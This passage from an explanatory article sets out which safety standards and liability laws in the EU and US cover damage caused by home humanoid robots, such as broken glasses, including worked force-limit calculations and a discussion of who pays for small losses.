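| ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively | Drafting began in 2025 | It is written for industrial robots, not homes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Its aims include protecting property "where appropriate" |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but not damage to the robot itself |
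| US Consumer Product Safety Act | In force since 1972 | No, it is concerned with injury, illness and death |
| US state product liability law | In force, with differences between states | Usually, but not damage to the robot itself |

ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits a home robot. It mainly addresses harm to people, but also covers domestic animals and property. The developer lists the hazards, judges how serious and likely each one is, and reduces the risks through the design, protective measures and instructions. Much of this depends on the developer's judgement. A robot can have a sound risk assessment for crushed fingers and still knock over wine glasses if the developer did not count the glasses as something to protect.

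ISO standards are voluntary in themselves. Many manufacturers follow the ones the EU has formally recognised for a law, because a product that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

#### Why a limit for people doesn't protect a glass

ISO/TS 15066, the source of the force limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*, sets the highest force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. It treats a person's hand as a mass on a spring. For a brief knock, the highest permitted speed follows from

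$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac1{m_H}+\frac1{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a hand, the specification gives a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 0.6 kg. With a robot arm of 3 kg, $\mu$ is 0.5 kg and the highest speed is

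$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{0.5\times75{,}000}}\approx1.4\text{ metres per second}.$$

At that speed the arm carries about 3 joules of kinetic energy, more than 300 times the energy needed to tip over the wine glass in the earlier example. The pressure limit may require a lower speed, but the gap is so large that a robot can easily meet the limit for hands and still knock all the glasses off a shelf.

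1X's safety figures for NEO also focus on injury to people. The company lists covered joints that can't pinch and a head injury criterion below 250. The criterion combines how hard and how long an impact accelerates the head, and US car crash tests use a limit of 700. 1X's page gives no comparable figure for damage to objects. Putting people first is sensible, but it doesn't mean that NEO won't break things.

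#### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An emergency stop usually makes a machine safer by cutting the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto a child or a table. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover robots that stay upright only by constantly correcting their balance. It applies only to industrial robots, which work where an employer can train the staff and fence off an area. Households have neither protection. Standards for home robots will probably adopt some of its principles, but meeting ISO 25785-1 does not show that a humanoid is safe in a home.

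### What European safety law adds

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006 and sets requirements for machines whose behaviour changes through learning. The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine, and the manufacturer must provide for recording data on safety-related decisions. A home robot that reaches across the counter for a pot is arguably within its movement space even if it pushes the coffee maker off, so the limit may not prevent ordinary side effects. The records could at least show what the robot was doing at the time.

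The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a vacuum with Wi-Fi is clearly one of these. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry and answers the door counts as a household appliance. If it does, the Radio Equipment Directive applies instead. That directive's safety requirements also include the protection of property, but neither law sets a numerical limit on the damage a robot may cause.

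None of these rules makes a good result in simulation sufficient proof of safety. ISO 13482 relies on several checks, including practical tests, measurements and examination of the software. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer of an autonomous machine must document how it tested and validated the system, and can include simulated tests. Simulated tests are most useful for showing that the developer looked for a hazard in many different rooms. Checking a limit on contact force requires hitting a measuring device with the real arm, because the force a simulator calculates depends heavily on its time step.

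### Who pays for the vase

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) is the rule that deals most directly with broken belongings. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, destroyed data and damaged property, unless the property is used only for work. The previous directive excluded property losses below €500, so it usually didn't cover a broken vase. The new directive has no minimum. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so the first robots it sells in the EU should fall under the new rules.

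The owner doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but must normally prove that the robot was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The cause of the side effect therefore matters less to a court than to an engineer. A robot can be defective because of a faulty reward, a faulty simulator or a clumsy arm. A court may also consider how the company presented the robot and how learning could change it.

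It is hard to predict how a court would treat a single broken glass. People break glasses too, so an owner may not be entitled to expect a robot that never does. A company raises the standard an owner can expect when it advertises "gentle and safe interactions", as 1X does. A robot that breaks 73 things a year would be an easier case than one that breaks a single glass, but the owner would need evidence of all 73 breakages.

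The directive helps owners obtain evidence. Once an owner has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a developer had measured damage in simulation and found that its policy often dropped plates, the logs might support the owner's claim. Choosing not to measure damage would give a developer little protection. In countries that allow the defence, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific knowledge at the time. The test depends on what was known in general, not on what the company knew, and Ni and colleagues had published their measurements of disturbance by 2021.

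#### The position in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company generally has 24 hours to report after learning of the problem. Such reports often lead to recalls. A company could plausibly have to report a humanoid that thrashes after a fall. Broken crockery wouldn't require a report, and is unlikely to lead to a recall, unless flying glass or a dropped knife also puts people at risk.

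An owner can still sue under state law, which generally allows claims for damage to property other than the product itself. In many states, an owner who claims the robot's design was defective would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The training experiments could support that argument, because the penalty for disturbance in the kitchen tests made the robot more careful while only slightly lowering its success rate. The company could answer that results from five simulated kitchens don't show how the same penalty would affect a humanoid in a real kitchen.

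#### Small losses and remote operators

Liability law gives companies little incentive to prevent damage when each loss is small. An owner who loses a $10 glass won't hire a lawyer or an expert on reinforcement learning, even if the law is on their side. In the example of 73 accidents a year, only the laptop is worth a claim. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would cause 730,000 accidents a year, and the companies might hear about very few of them. Refunds and bad reviews will probably do more than the courts to discourage this kind of damage.

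Liability can also depend on who was operating the robot remotely. If a 1X employee steers NEO into a vase, the robot may have worked perfectly, and the claim would more likely rest on the employee's negligence than on a defect. If the owner was steering, there may be nobody else to blame. A dispute can therefore depend on the record of who or what controlled the arm, which the company has but the owner may not.

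Insurance could cover small losses without a dispute over the cause, but insurers first need to know what they are covering. Alvy reports that when Genatowski tried to add her robot to her home policy, the insurer thought the call was a prank. She has since argued that each humanoid should have a digital identity. Rudolphina's *Presenting… Emily Genatowski* (2026) quotes her as saying that this would make registries, safety certificates, maintenance logs and insurance policies possible. If the maintenance logs also recorded hours in use, insurers could compare them with claims to calculate a damage rate, which nobody can do today.
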